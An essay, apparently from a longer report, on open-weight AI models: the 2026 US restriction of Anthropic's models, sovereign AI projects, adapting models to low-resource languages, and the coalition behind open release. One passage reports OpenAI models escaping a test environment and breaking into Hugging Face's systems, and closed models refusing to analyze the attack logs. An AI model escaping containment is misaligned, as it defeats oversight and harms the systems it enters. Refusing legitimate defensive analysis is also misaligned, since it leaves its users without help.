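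The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On June 26, it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected "trusted partners", all of them American. On June 30 it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos to international partners. As conditions of the return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

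Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Before June 12, a careful lawyer could have told a foreign ministry that Washington probably lacked the power to control remote use this way.

Governments abroad reacted within days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said it is "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted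 the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). India's government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*).

Open weights were a minor theme in all this. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected responses from seven European politicians, none of whom mentioned open weights. Those who proposed a remedy mostly wanted more investment in national companies, especially France's Mistral, which does publish weights, though nobody gave that as the reason. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported that India's debate did include calls to embrace open-source models, along with a proposed fund of $5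 billion a year. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive backup for some purposes.

The episode is the best available test of the access argument, and the result is mixed. A ministry that lost Fable 5 that evening could have switched to GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model. The best open-weight models trailed the closed ones by several months, so another closed model was the better substitute for most purposes. Having open weights ready would therefore have helped little during those 19 days.

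Downloaded weights would matter much more in a wider cutoff, which became easier to imagine on June 26, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. A foreign ministry with contracts at both companies would have found that the same government could restrict both. Buying from several American companies protects against one company failing or changing its mind, but not against a decision by that government. If the ministry has downloaded weights, it can keep using at least those models. Models a few months behind the frontier are fine for translating documents or answering citizens' questions, but less reassuring for an agency that defends networks against attackers who may have newer ones.

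The episode also shows that this benefit is closely tied to the misuse objection. Published weights would have kept Fable 5 running in London and Delhi, but no one could then have controlled the jailbreak, however dangerous it was.

### What the weights leave out

The largest open models need many chips to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Processing text takes additional memory, and serving a whole civil service would take many times as many chips.

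Most governments buy these chips from the country whose AI services they want to avoid relying on. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. It concludes that a national data center moves a country's exposure to a different layer of American technology without eliminating it.

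A state that runs downloaded weights may still depend on American GPUs, but losing access to new chips would hurt it more slowly than losing access to a hosted model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers lost the model the same day. If the US government stopped GPU sales to a country, the chips already installed there would keep running for years, and the country would have time to find other suppliers or negotiate. This holds only for chips the state controls, because an American cloud company could cut off rented ones about as fast as Anthropic cut off its model.

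Chips also need electricity, and Nolan lists high energy costs, scarce capital and regulation among the obstacles to building data centers in Europe. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, would rather see Europe develop smaller, more efficient models that run in smaller data centers. Open weights suit that approach because a ministry can take a small model and specialize it.

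The price of a closed model also covers the developer's engineers, who keep the service running, repair security flaws and watch for abuse. A state that runs its own copy has to hire its own engineers to do this. Training a competitive model takes even rarer skills, and CNAS lists talent, computing power, data and capital as things that only a handful of countries have enough of.

Training data is missing too, so a state that wants to train its own model has to start over. In South Korea, for example, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 from scratch with government support. It collected about ten trillion tokens of text and pretrained the model for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips, or between 1.8 and 2.7 million GPU-hours. Few governments are preparing to do this. Projects to build national datasets or data-sharing platforms made up only 5 percent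 of the new projects CNAS recorded in the first half of 2026.

Finally, having a model's weights does not guarantee access to later models. A downloaded model contains no information about events after its training. Its owner can update it through continued pretraining, which means training it further on a large body of raw text, but its general abilities will gradually fall behind those of newer models. Most governments depend on someone else to publish a newer model to replace it.

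### How governments build their models

CNAS has tried to count the governments in this position. The first release of its index, with data to January 2026, covers 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions, 50 of them for language models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift newsletter essay by Pablo Chavez, one of the index's three authors, reports that 40 of those 50 projects disclose how they built their models. Of the 40, 17 trained from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both.

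The 23 projects that used an open base named 36 base models between them, because some combined several.

| Base model | Developer | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (US) | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 |
| Gemma | Google (US) | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI (US) | 3 |
| Other | | 1 |

These figures are good evidence that governments use open weights for sovereignty projects, since more than half of the projects that disclose a method relied on them. The projects also depend heavily on a few companies, with Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba supplying 32 of the 36 base models. Llama accounts for 14 of the 36, or 39 percent. Assuming no project counted Llama twice, 61 percent of the projects that started from an open base used it.

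Governments also tend to release the models they build. Of the 50 projects, 43 had released their weights or promised to. Of those, 26 used permissive licenses, 11 attached conditions such as noncommercial use, and six had announced a release but not yet made one. Only three projects were clearly closed, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam, and the status of the other four was unclear.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) provides much less evidence of how well sovereign AI projects work. It counts a pilot in one ministry the same as a national program, although the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed. It covers only projects with material public investment, so it omits agencies that simply download and use Llama. It also excludes the United States and China. Neither a list of base models nor a count of downloads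 can show what a government would have done without those models.

By June 2026, the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries. Meta's Llama was still the most common base, used in 14 of the 25 projects that disclosed one; in January it was 14 of 23. The comparison is rough because CNAS may have revised some entries, but it suggests that hardly any government started a new project on Llama in those months.

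Models trained from scratch reached about 40 percent of all model projects, a new high. CNAS says governments choose this route because they worry about losing access to foreign providers. Nobody can take back a copy of Llama that a government has already downloaded, but the worry makes sense if it is about the models governments will want in three years, or about losing the skills to train one.

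### Meta, Alibaba and the next version

The companies that supply the base models can change their minds about openness, and two of the four largest have shown signs of doing so.

In the spring of 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company had reviewed its new Muse Spark model for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities crossed the company's "high risk" threshold. Wang said that Muse Spark "in its current form" was not suitable for open sourcing. Meta therefore withheld a successor to Llama, the most popular base for national models, because of the risk of misuse. Governments that had built on Llama had no part in that decision, and even those that share Meta's concern about biological weapons have to find another base.

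Alibaba's change of course is vaguer. Chavez writes that the company is signaling a more closed approach to Qwen, which makes its future as an open family uncertain. But Alibaba had not stopped publishing weights by the autumn. In early November 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) was running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop, which is possible only with the weights. That model is far smaller than Kimi K3, but it may be enough for many national projects, since about two-thirds of the sovereign models that governments have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

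By December 2026, Amazon and Moonshot had replaced Meta and Alibaba as the makers of the leading American and Chinese open-weight models. This is encouraging for governments that depend on open weights, because new suppliers appeared as established ones grew more cautious. But none of these companies is obliged to publish its next model, and if stronger models keep crossing thresholds like Meta's, several of them could stop at about the same time.

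A state that has collected good legal texts, translations and test questions can reuse them when it changes supplier and fine-tunes a different base model, though it has to pay for the computing again. A government that cares about sovereignty should therefore probably spend more on data than most governments do now.

National projects could also supply one another with models. SK Telecom published A.X K1 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, even commercially. Chavez expects models like this to matter more to countries that only fine-tune existing models if the large companies publish less. These models lag far behind the frontier, so they would be a fallback only for ordinary government work.

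### Chinese weights as a second dependence

More national projects have been adopting Qwen as Llama stalls. Chavez found only one that used Qwen before 2025, Singapore's SEA-LION. During 2025, one new project adopted it each quarter: two in Thailand, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Uganda. Egypt had also adopted it by mid-2026. Chavez estimated that at this pace Chinese weights could account for about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027, if Alibaba keeps releasing its weights openly.

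Critics object that a country which turns from American services to Chinese weights has only swapped one dependence for another. Defenders reply that the new dependence is different in kind, because a downloaded copy can't be switched off. For the same reason, Leicht thinks governments can use open Chinese models as backups with relatively little risk. The defenders are right about continued access, since Beijing could not do to Thailand's model what Washington did to Fable 5 as long as Thailand runs the model on its own machines.

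This reply works only for weights that a country actually holds. Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, was developed with direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI, which reportedly supplied a proprietary base model. If Kazakhstan needs 01.AI's help to repair or update AlemLLM, it depends on that company much as a customer of Anthropic depends on Anthropic.

The objection still holds mainly for future versions. A government that adapts Qwen today can keep the result indefinitely, but Alibaba will decide whether to release a better model, and the Chinese government may also have a say if it adopts the export controls it has drafted. Users of Llama depend on Meta and Washington in the same way, so this part of the objection applies to any foreign supplier. A government can reduce the risk by testing several base models and keeping copies of each, which costs little more than storage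 and staff time. This would follow Carney's advice to have more than one option, which open weights make much cheaper.

A downloaded model still reflects its developers' choices about what to teach it, including political ones. A government can test for political slant and correct some of it through fine-tuning. Sabotage is harder to rule out, and running the model locally doesn't protect against flaws in the code or advice it produces. The risk depends on the use, so a ministry that wants Qwen to write software for the power grid should demand much stronger evidence that it is safe than a tourism office would need.

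The United Arab Emirates relies on both China and the United States for AI. Its open reasoning model K2-Think, released in September 2025, is built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and months earlier the country had announced Stargate UAE, a large data center project with American partners. China cannot recall the weights, and the United States cannot quickly disable chips that the Emirates already own. But the country depends on China for newer weights and on the United States for newer chips, and either could object to the other's involvement.

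## The language argument: adapting open models to neglected languages

Ugandans speak about 40 languages. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, adapted Qwen to create Sunflower, a model intended to understand nearly all of them. In *Sunflower* (2025), Akera, Ouma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks in Acholi how to apply for a passport. Sunflower explained which office to go to, while ChatGPT took the question to be about a distance in kilometers.

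Acholi is a low-resource language, meaning that it has little digital text and few tools, regardless of how many people speak it. Companies that build models for a global market choose languages by number of speakers, available data and likely revenue. Africa alone has more than 2,000 living languages, while ChatGPT officially supported 59 languages worldwide in 2025. Speakers who can adapt a published model don't have to wait for a company to support their language.

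### Why general models serve some languages badly

Models learn languages from text, so they usually do best in languages with a lot of it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. All of them did better in English than on average in the African languages, and the report links the differences to the resources available for each language. The gap also depends on the task. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but translation is harder because the model also has to write the language.

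The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, causes a separate problem. It uses a fixed list of pieces called a vocabulary. Most recent vocabularies have between 100,000 and 260,000 pieces, and developers fill them with whatever occurs most often in their text. Common English words usually get their own piece. If the vocabulary barely covers a script, the tokenizer splits words in that script into single characters, or even into the bytes that computers use to store characters. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) counted 1.22 tokens per English word and 8.97 per Amharic word with GPT-5's tokenizer.

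Providers charge by the token, so splitting raises the cost of each sentence. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, ran 2,009 sentences with professional translations through several tokenizers. On GPT-4o's, an average English sentence takes about 26 tokens. At the model's price of $10 per million tokens of output, writing a million such sentences costs about 26 × $10 = $260. The same sentences cost more in Indian languages:

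| Language | Tokens per sentence | Cost of writing a million sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | $260 |
| Hindi | 41 | $410 |
| Odia | 131 | $1,310 |
| Santali | 358 | $3,580 |

Users also wait longer, because a model writes one token at a time. Less of their text fits into the model's context window, the amount it can process at once. Somide calculates that a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words but only 14,000 Amharic ones.

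Counting tokens per word exaggerates the gap with English for languages that pack a lot into each word. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, instead counted all the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. On the same tokenizer, Zulu needed 1.6 times as many tokens as English, compared with 2.3 times in Somide's per-word count. For Yoruba, whose words are short, Câmara's ratio was higher than Somide's, at 3.1 against 1.9. In both counts, Amharic needed around seven times as many tokens as English.

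The problem extends beyond a few unusual scripts. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) covers 124 translations of the same texts and finds that the median language needs 1.7 to 2.2 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. Mizo, an Indian language written in Latin script, needs about twice as many as English on nearly every tokenizer that Arimbur and colleagues tested.

The choice of supplier can matter more than the tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly bill for a customer support bot that handles 100,000 chats. On GPT-4o it would cost about $600 in English and $3,000 in Odia. On Sarvam 105B, an open model from the Indian company Sarvam AI with a tokenizer built for Indian languages, the Odia bot would cost about $54. Most of the difference between the two Odia figures comes from Sarvam's lower price per token. The estimate doesn't cover the quality of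 the answers, and its authors work for a company that has developed its own tokenizer.

Having the weights doesn't fix the tokenizer either. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o, but about 4.5 times as many on the open-weight Qwen2.5 and Mistral. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models split text exactly as GPT-5 does. Google's open Gemma 4 is much better for Amharic, which takes 2.5 times as many tokens as English, so a team adapting a model can use far fewer tokens by choosing the right base.

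Developers also lack tests in many languages, and are unlikely to fix faults they can't see. AfriMMLU, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions in 16 African languages, includes only three of the languages Sunflower covers. SEA-HELM, the main test suite for Southeast Asia, added Burmese and Malay only in its latest version, bringing its total to seven languages.

### How people adapt a model

Adapting a model starts with collecting text, and for many languages the web is a poor source. Sunbird began with existing digital collections, including Bible translations in 28 languages, some of them archaic. It scanned out-of-print books and school textbooks, and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station with a speech model it had fine-tuned on ten Ugandan languages. It also machine-translated English sentences into languages with very little text. After removing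 duplicates and clutter, the team had about 750 million characters. This is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used to train the Llama models, but much of it had never been online.

Next, the team extends the tokenizer by adding frequent words and word parts from the new language to its vocabulary. The model represents each piece as a list of numbers called an embedding, so every new piece needs an embedding and a matching entry in the layer that chooses the next token. The team estimates starting values from pieces the model already knows and refines them through training. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) extended the tokenizer of Gemma 3 12B for Ukrainian in this way. The new tokenizer fit about 50 percent more text into each token, and the model ran almost 50 percent faster.

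Many teams keep the base model's tokenizer because a mistake in changing it can damage what the model already knows. AI Singapore, a government-backed program, kept the original tokenizer when it built its latest Southeast Asian models on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), that tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the one in an earlier SEA-LION model. The developers concluded that more training text may bring diminishing returns when the tokenizer handles a language badly. Sarvam-M, an older Sarvam model, kept the tokenizer of its Mistral base and needs 13 times as many tokens for Odia as for English. Sarvam's newer models have their own tokenizer and need 1.4 times as many.

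Continued pretraining on the collected text then teaches the model the language. If the team trains only on the new language, the model may lose other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sunbird therefore mixed in example conversations, and AI Singapore added code, mathematics, and translations paired with English. For the larger Sunflower model, this stage took about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, or about 64 GPU-hours.

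After continued pretraining, a model can write the language but may not answer questions well, so developers fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses. Sunbird used about 2,300 translation tasks and 700 general requests. The model then translated well but made up facts and sometimes repeated the same word endlessly, so the team trained it further on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. AI Singapore used a much larger Nemotron model to guide its smaller models' answers.

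Finally, native speakers test the result. Sunbird worked with Makerere University to produce test passages in 31 languages, covering everyday situations such as a visit to the doctor or a banking transaction. Volunteers also tried to break the model and found that it rarely understood slang and sometimes answered in the wrong language. A question in Dopadhola, for which Sunbird had little text, might get a reply in Acholi, a related language. Automatic scoring could easily miss this kind of error, which a speaker would notice at once.

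### Which steps need the weights

A closed provider can sell fine-tuning as a service, in which customers upload examples and the provider trains a private version of its model that runs on the provider's servers. This covers only part of the process of adapting a model to a neglected language.

| Step | Does the team need the weights? |
|---|---|
| Collecting text | No |
| Extending the tokenizer | Yes, unless the developer changes it |
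| Continued pretraining | Yes, unless the developer agrees to run it |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | No, if the provider sells fine-tuning |
| Testing with native speakers | No |

Fine-tuning on instructions is probably enough for a language the model already knows well. A Kenyan ministry that wants letters in formal Swahili could buy this fine-tuning from a closed provider. For Acholi, it probably wouldn't be enough. Câmara points to research in which fine-tuning readily changed a model's style and format but taught it new facts slowly, and made it more likely to invent things as it learned those facts. Câmara runs a company that sells an alternative to fine-tuned foreign models, but the Ugandan project is consistent with this view, since it used continued pretraining to teach the languages and fine-tuning to teach the model how to respond.

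A closed developer could do this adaptation itself, and probably better, since it has stronger models and more chips. A language community could offer its text to Google or OpenAI and ask them to include it in training. The language argument therefore depends on whether developers are willing to do the work and communities are willing to hand over their text. For languages with many speakers, both may well be willing. The case for releasing weights is stronger for small languages that offer companies little revenue.

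### What recent projects used and gained

The SEA-LION and Sunflower projects adapted models at very different scales. SEA-HELM scores run up to 100. The translation score, chrF, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a translation's character sequences match those in a human translation.

| Model | Base model | Text for continued pretraining | Computing | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
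| SEA-LION v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | 150 billion tokens | about 4,500 GPU-hours | 46.9 to 51.6 (SEA-HELM) |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | 33.5 billion tokens | about 8,700 GPU-hours | 49.3 to 63.4 (SEA-HELM) |
| Sunflower 32B | Qwen 3 32B | 0.75 billion characters | 64 GPU-hours, continued pretraining only | 0.19 to 0.40 (chrF, 31 languages) |

Adapting a model costs much less than training one from scratch. South Korea's A.X K1 took at least 200 times as many GPU-hours to pretrain as the larger SEA-LION model needed in total. If a GPU-hour costs $3, Sunflower's continued pretraining cost less than $200. The translators, scanning and radio transcripts must have cost far more, and open weights don't reduce those costs.

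The gains in Southeast Asia are largest where the base model was weakest. The larger SEA-LION model's Tamil score rose from 22 to 56 and its Burmese score from 5 to 31, though Burmese is still far behind Indonesian at 73. The smaller model trained on more than four times as much text and improved much less, so the strength of the base model probably matters more than the volume of text. The smaller model's scores on knowledge questions even fell, from 63 to 56 in Vietnamese and from 62 to 53 in Malay.

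Latam-GPT, a project led from Chile, trained Llama 3.1 70B on another 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English, many of them from Latin America. Plenty of text already exists in Spanish and Portuguese, so the project aims to improve the model's regional knowledge. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) found a gap in such knowledge in GPT-4.1 mini, which correctly answered 88 percent of questions about Spanish culture but 81.5 percent of those about Spanish-speaking Latin America.

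Ukraine is adapting Google's Gemma 3 into a national model called Siaivo ("radiance"). According to Digital State's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*, the telecom operator Kyivstar is paying for development and will hand the model to the state. The first public test was due in spring 2026. By August the government planned to open the model to users in January 2027, according to *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The main difficulty is collecting and checking data from about 90 institutions. The state archives have supplied more than 10 terabytes, some of it still on paper.

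Ukrainians already have a good open model in MamayLM, which the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT adapted from Gemma 3. It runs on a single GPU, and INSAIT says it matches or beats open models up to five times its size on Ukrainian tests. The national project may still be worthwhile for its archives and legal texts, which the government plans to publish along with the model. If the project added only fluent Ukrainian, its delays would be harder to justify.

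Training from scratch, as Switzerland did with Apertus, costs more but lets a developer choose the tokenizer and the mix of languages at the start. This isn't realistic for most low-resource languages, which have too little text to train a capable model on their own. An adapted model has already learned facts, reasoning and grammar from other languages.

### Adapted models against closed ones

Even if an adapted open model improves on its base model, people might still be better off with a closed one. The best evidence on this comes from Uganda and is mixed.

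Akera and colleagues compared their Sunflower models with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-3 and DeepSeek's chat model on translation to and from 31 Ugandan languages. Sunflower did best in 24. On translation into English, the larger version scored 0.435 on chrF against 0.408 for Gemini, the strongest competitor. On translation from English, it scored 0.357 against Gemini's 0.301, though Gemini was slightly ahead on BLEU, another common measure. The developers designed the test themselves and had trained their model mainly for translation.

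Sunflower scored far below GPT-4o on knowledge and reasoning. On AfriMMLU's questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, it averaged 41.7 percent, compared with 64.8 percent for GPT-4o and 28.2 percent for Sunflower's Qwen base. Sunflower is the better choice for translating a leaflet into Lugbara, but a student with a science question in Swahili would do better with GPT-4o.

Closed models also do better on other African tests. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) tested models on African culture, in text and in speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every open-weight model and did about as well in African languages as in English. The open models did worse in African languages, and some of the smaller ones got almost nothing right without multiple-choice options. Larger open models were not reliably better. These results mostly show how far general open models lag behind, and they leave open how much careful adaptation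 would close the gap.

Adaptation can even make a model worse at a particular task. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) adapted Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 to African languages through continued pretraining. When *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) tested models as tutors for English speakers learning African languages, the adapted models did worse than the base models they were built from. The study suggests that this was because the additional training on code, mathematics and synthetic text didn't suit tutoring, and because the lessons were mostly in English.

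INSAIT says MamayLM beats GPT-5 mini in Ukrainian conversations about Ukrainian topics. That is a good result for a model that fits on one GPU, but GPT-5 mini is a small, cheap model and was never OpenAI's best. The SEA-LION scores above, for Southeast Asian languages, measure gains over Nvidia's models and don't include a comparison with closed models. The Sarvam comparison for Indian languages covers cost but not quality.

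The closed models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Their developers have since released stronger ones, and open base models have improved too. I expect adapted open models to generally remain competitive on translation and on languages that large companies ignore, and closed models to remain ahead on questions that also require broad knowledge. As closed models learn more languages, the language argument will probably apply to fewer languages, though still to a very large number.

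### How safety training carries over between languages

Most of the examples in safety training are in English and a few other major languages. The training carries over unevenly to other languages, and generally less well to those the model understands poorly. A model may fail to recognize a harmful request, or refuse a harmless one because it misread a word. Poor medical advice in fluent Luganda is also a safety problem, and probably far more common than either mistake.

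Local adaptation can fix some of this. Sunbird's volunteers looked for unsafe and biased answers, and the team wrote new training examples to correct the problems they found. SEA-HELM now tests whether models can recognize prompts and answers that are inappropriate in a particular culture, which a translated American test would often miss. Ukraine has formed a committee of more than 70 specialists, including some in ethics and law, to assess Siaivo.

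Adaptation can also weaken safeguards by accident. The risk is probably greater with continued pretraining than with ordinary fine-tuning, because continued pretraining changes the weights more and uses text that doesn't teach a model when to refuse. A team that measures only translation quality won't notice that the safeguards are weaker. An adapted copy also runs without a closed provider's filters, and a university's own filters would need to work in the neglected language.

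Teams can reduce this risk by testing safety before and after adaptation, in both English and the new language. They could also keep safety examples in the training mix, as they do with code and mathematics to prevent forgetting. Both take few resources compared with collecting the text, but a small team may not have anyone who knows how to do them.

### Who makes the argument, and what they ask for

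Researchers from the language communities make the most practical version of the argument. The Masakhane initiative has coordinated the creation of translation data across many African languages. Akera and colleagues think a series of small models, built by communities for their own regions, could bring AI support to most of the world's languages, and they offer Uganda as a template. These researchers need open weights, but their main shortages are text, tests and computing power. Somide asks the companies that build base models to fix the tokenizer, since users can't do so through prompting or fine-tuning.

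A 2024 policy brief addressed to the G20 group of major economies, published by Open Future, proposed treating open AI models as digital public goods. It cited the dominance of English-trained models as evidence that much of the world goes unrepresented. It called for public computing, a fund for open datasets (including ones in under-resourced languages), and industry standards for releasing weights safely. The brief also warned against companies that extract data from marginalized communities, so its support for openness did not extend to putting every community's recordings online. It said most claims of substantial misuse risk from open models lacked validation, a judgment that predates the laboratory trials and cyber tests of 2025 and 2026.

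Some governments combine the language argument with sovereignty. In the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, explained the choice of Gemma by writing that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". The institute advises middle powers not to train national models from scratch, because such models quickly fall behind, and to spend instead on adapting open models, on national datasets and on shared tests. That advice fits the evidence from Uganda and Southeast Asia.

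Related ideas received their widest endorsement at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first global AI summit in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration says that the world realizes AI's promise only when all of humanity shares the benefits. Its seven pillars include democratizing AI resources and social empowerment (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom endorsed it, and the total reached 88 countries and international organizations by the end of the summit, or 91 according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

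Language communities can cite the declaration when they ask for money or data, but democratizing AI resources is a broad goal that doesn't require releasing weights. A government could pursue it by paying for a dataset in Acholi or subsidizing subscriptions to a closed chatbot.

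## How different interests come to support the same release policy

Nvidia sells chips, Sunbird AI wants a model that understands Acholi, and many ministries outside the United States want one that Washington can't switch off. They have little else in common, but all of them benefit when developers publish weights. Two theories, one from a political scientist and one from an economist, help explain how such different groups come to back the same policy.

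### Shared stories and shared rules

In 1993 the political scientist Maarten Hajer defined a discourse coalition as a combination of story lines, the actors who repeat them and the practices that fit them (quoted in Powerbase's *Discourse coalition*). A story line is a simple account of a problem that people can repeat without going into the details. Members of a coalition can have different interests, and even understand the story differently, as long as they keep telling it.

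*Christians, Feminists, Liberals, Socialists, Workers and Employers* describes how, in the Netherlands around 2000, all the groups in its title agreed to bring a "life-course perspective" into social security, so that the system would anticipate how people want to divide their lives between work, care, education and leisure. According to this account, the groups could agree because each could interpret the central story line in its own way.

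Hajer developed the theory by studying acid rain. His 2002 article *Diskurzuselemzés és a szakpolitikák vizsgálata*, which appeared in Hungarian translation, points out that people can blame a stand of dead trees on drought, cold or wind, or on pollution. Dead trees become a political problem only in the pollution story, because then someone is responsible and a government can do something about it. Britain long resisted this story, and its government denied that sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from its coal-fired power stations caused damage abroad (Hajer 1995, *Acid rain in Great Britain*). In Hajer's theory, policy changes when a new story becomes dominant (Hudson gives a short summary in *Discourse Coalitions*).

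In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed rules, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that companies sometimes feared he would get rid of rules that were costly to them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competitors. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* reports that by 1999 economists and legal scholars had applied the idea to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

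Hajer's theory requires the members of a coalition to tell a shared story, while Yandle's allows bootleggers to profit from a Sunday closing law without ever speaking in its favor. Applying Hajer's theory therefore means studying the words a coalition uses, and applying Yandle's means studying who makes money from the rule. Both help explain the support for open weights, although here the companies that profit also make the moral case themselves. Yandle wrote mostly about people who want a regulation, but his reasoning also covers people who want to prevent one.

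### What each supporter gains

| Supporters | What they gain from open weights | Argument they mostly use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | More organizations that need chips | Wider access, security, sovereignty |
| Cloud hosts | Customers who need somewhere to run a downloaded model | Choice and control for customers |
| Model-sharing platforms | Models to host and users to attract | Collaboration |
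| Start-ups | Capable models at low cost | Competition |
| Academic researchers | Models they can look inside and change | Scientific progress |
| States without a leading lab | A model that no supplier can withdraw | Sovereignty |
| Language communities | A base model to adapt | Inclusion |
| Human-rights groups | AI tools that governments can't monitor | Freedom and privacy |

None of these groups supports open weights mainly to reduce emissions. The developers who make the emissions argument in their papers had other reasons to publish.

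How a company earns money helps predict its position on open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that Nvidia also has a defensive motive, because if many organizations train and run models, none of them might become strong enough to develop its own chips.

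In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) described the purchase as a bet that open-source AI will drive growth while Nvidia's major customers increasingly compete with it. Nvidia was already the platform's largest contributor of open models and data. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the platform would keep supporting every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia keeps that promise, the deal will change little for the platform's 18 million users. But it would put a chip maker in charge of the main place to download weights, giving one company two commercial reasons to defend open release, its chip sales and the platform itself.

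Hugging Face also has a practical reason to value open models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that commercial closed models refused, on security grounds, to analyze the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself.

Start-ups mostly want to save money. Nearly 200 of them asked the Trump administration not to cut off Chinese open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Suhail Doshi, the founder of one of them, predicted that a ban would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business and force the rest to buy from Anthropic. Because he was describing his own costs, his prediction is probably better evidence of what founders fear than of how many companies would fail.

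Academics want models whose internals they can examine. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. Language communities gain a model to build on, but some public developers want more than that. Sweden's developers, for instance, trained their own model, GPT-SW3, because ChatGPT did poorly in Swedish and other Nordic languages, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025). Their decision to train their own model combines the language and sovereignty arguments.

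Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation makes the human-rights case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). Gladstein imagines a dissident who plans a protest with AI. If she uses Claude or ChatGPT, her government could get her questions through a legal request or a spy in the company. She can avoid that by running a model on her own laptop. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. Gladstein admits that running models locally is still in its early stages and that models small enough for a phone can't yet power the personal assistants activists need. The benefit is therefore largest for activists with a good computer.

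### The July 2026 letter

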